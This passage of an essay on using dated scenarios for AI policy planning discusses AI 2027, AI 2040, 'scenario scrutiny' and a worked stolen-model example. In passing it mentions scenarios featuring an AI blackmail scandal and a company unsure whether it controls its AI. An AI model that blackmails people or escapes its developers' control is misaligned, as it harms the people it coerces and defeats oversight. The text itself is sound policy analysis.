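One group also wrote out a path to its scenario, in which the world agrees by treaty to stop AI development at roughly the level of GPT-5. In the story, OpenAI develops GPT-5 in mid-2025, and the real model came out that August. But China still has no model as good as GPT-4 when the story's pause begins, after an AI blackmail scandal in 2026. In reality, according to the Government Office for Science, China became the leader in open-weight models after DeepSeek's January 2025 release. The story's China accepts the treaty to gain access to computing power, and it would have more reason to refuse if it had strong models of its own.

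### Explaining a risk to outsiders

People who don't follow AI often find the danger hard to picture because they can't see how the present could lead to it. A dated scenario that explains its steps helps, because it starts in a world they recognise and changes it a little at a time. *AI 2027* reached far more people than its writers expected. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it "went mega viral" and that he thinks it helped the discussion, though he is not a neutral judge.

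Popularity doesn't show that readers understood the risk better. In the mock-jury experiment, story order helped whichever side used it. So a planner's story about a risk would work nearly as well if the risk were exaggerated. It would be fairer to print the estimated chance next to the story and add a sentence or two on other ways the same harm could happen.

Snapshots can also be used to persuade. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, contrasts two versions of the world in 2028 to argue for policies that would keep the United States ahead of China in AI. Comparing two end states quickly shows what is at stake, but readers have to look elsewhere for reasons to believe that the policies would lead to one rather than the other. They have good reason to check, because Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and could benefit from the policies.

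For busy officials, who may have no time for either kind of story, the AI Futures Project recommends a short list of the main ideas. When a commenter asked who its posts were for, Kokotajlo answered that the group cares most about getting the ideas right, then about explaining them clearly to a wide audience, and perhaps only third about reaching specific powerful groups. Those priorities would explain why its scenarios take a form that is hard for a busy minister to get through.

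### Writing the policy out

The AI Futures Project uses the name "scenario scrutiny" for testing a policy by writing a plausible story in which it makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next, and whether the world is "in equilibrium", which here means that no actor has an obvious way to serve its own interests better. A writer who can't finish the story has learned something about the policy. Its post lists six problems that the exercise can reveal:

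- The proposal may be an empty appeal to good values. Somebody who calls for democratic, multinational development of AGI may have no plan beyond approving of democracy.
- It may rest on a bad analogy. Retraining suits workers whose old jobs disappear, but AGI could soon do their new jobs too.
- Its author may have stopped too early. The essayist Gwern asks what a country that wins the AI race by a year would actually do with that year.
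- Some actor may have to ignore its own incentives, as when countries that want to race sign a treaty and never look for a way out of it.
- Parts of the plan may not fit together, like the pause that needed technology nobody had built.
- It may miss the main problem.

The last of these gets the most discussion. In *AI 2027*, a company has to decide whether to keep using an AI that it may not control, with a Chinese competitor two months behind. The post identifies nothing that a law making AI companies liable for harm would change at that moment. But it concedes that someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI has a different story in mind, where courts still function and liability could matter a great deal. Scrutinizing the stories has at least made clear that the disagreement is about which future is more plausible.

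The test works best on grand plans. For a smaller measure, the post suggests imagining a scenario where the measure matters, then asking how likely that scenario is and how much the writer had to change the expected course of events to reach it. These questions are a sensible precaution, because a determined author can write a success story for almost anything. The post also says that passing the test doesn't make a policy good. It compares a scenario to the blueprint in a builder's bid, which the client should require but which isn't enough to win the contract.

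For example, suppose somebody responds to the stolen-model story by proposing that the government impose security rules on a laboratory as soon as there is evidence of a theft. In the written version, the model is stolen in July 2028 and the government imposes the rules in January 2029. The rules protect the next model, but by then the rival has had the stolen one for six months. The person proposing the rules might still want them, but would have to explain why officials shouldn't prepare them in 2027.

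One commenter objected that the equilibrium test fails when leaders act on ego or whim. Kokotajlo replied that he doesn't claim the world is in equilibrium. He counts it against a plan if the plan works only when a major actor behaves contrary to its incentives, but he would accept a good argument that the actor will do so. Another commenter pointed out that every scenario also assumes somebody has the authority to decide, verify and enforce. A writer can skip over this by writing "the government pauses training" without saying which official signs the order or what happens when a company sues.

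*AI 2040* is the team's most thorough use of the method, and the results are mixed. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the plan avoids the hardest part of the bargain. China gets access to algorithms and time to catch up, which would appeal to Beijing but probably be unacceptable to Washington. If Friedman is right, the writers assumed good choices from the American government, the party most likely to refuse the deal. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement noticed another gap in the plan, since an American government this worried about AI might simply take over the companies.

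Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he may have put events in the wrong order. In the scenario, little of importance happens until the deal with China. He now thinks that serious American rules would probably come first and make the deal easier to reach. The team spent most of a year writing the scenario but didn't notice this in time. Outside critics are therefore an important part of the method, as the team itself says.

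Scenario scrutiny improves a single plan by following it through one detailed story. Convergence Analysis' approach compares strategies across many conditions, but in less detail. A government could use Convergence Analysis' approach to choose two or three strategies, then write a detailed story for each.

### Combining the forms

A planner who has to do several of these tasks at once can build one scenario that serves them all. The steps are in this order because each uses the result of the one before:

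1. Draw the causal map, and write a sentence explaining each important arrow.
2. Give every arrow a delay, as a range.
3. Add the events that the calendar fixes, and check which delays cross them.
4. Write one path through the map in date order, and ask at each step what every actor would do.
5. Write rival paths, each with a change that could alter the decision.

For the stolen model, suppose the theft comes three to twelve months after automation, and the rules four to twelve months after the theft. If automation happens in January 2028, the theft falls between April 2028 and January 2029, and the rules between August 2028 and January 2030. The second range includes both the November 2028 election and the January 2029 inauguration, so the writer has to decide whether the old administration or the new one makes the rules, and why. If automation happens a year later, the rules come between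 August 2029 and January 2031. The new administration certainly makes them, but the congressional elections of November 2030 may interfere.

The written path might keep the original dates. One rival path could delay automation, and another could have an employee steal the model, so that no break-ins give warning. In a third, the theft fails and an accident leads to the rules. The writer doesn't need a path for every combination. If the laboratory would take the same precautions in two paths, the writer needs only one of them.

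Scenarios with different dates are useful even when the causes stay the same. In *AI 2040*, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the agreement, compared with 2027 in the earlier scenario. Kokotajlo explained that the team is uncertain about the date and wants its scenarios to cover different years. He personally considers 2030 rather late, while it is the median estimate of Thomas Larsen, who led the project.

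The combined form takes more work than any of its parts. A team with a year can produce something like *AI 2040*, with more than a dozen supplements. Most planners have a few days, and the AI Futures Project thinks even a one-page scenario is better than none. A small team could draw a map of five or six events, write one page in date order, and add a paragraph for each rival path. The team should leave time for outsiders to criticize the map before anyone writes the story, because the map is quicker to revise.

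A causal map also makes a scenario harder to read. *AI 2027* runs to about 50 pages without one, and a diagram with 40 arrows would put off most readers. The team can give most readers the dated path and a list of the decisions it affects, and keep the map and delays for critics. The path should mark which details matter, because readers may otherwise spend a meeting arguing about incidental ones, such as whether the theft happens in July or August.

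The numbers are the most dangerous part, because a calculation makes guesses look like measurements. In the example, the probability of rules is 0.2 + 0.6t, where t is the chance of a theft. If the laboratory can say only that t is between 0.3 and 0.7, cutting it to 0.1 lowers the chance of rules by 12 to 36 percentage points. If the second arrow is also weaker than the team thought, with rules following 50% of thefts and coming 30% of the time without one, the reduction is 4 to 12 points. The team should work out whether the security upgrade is still worth buying if the reduction is only 4 points. If it is, the laboratory can go ahead without settling the other numbers. If it isn't, the team knows which arrow to investigate first.
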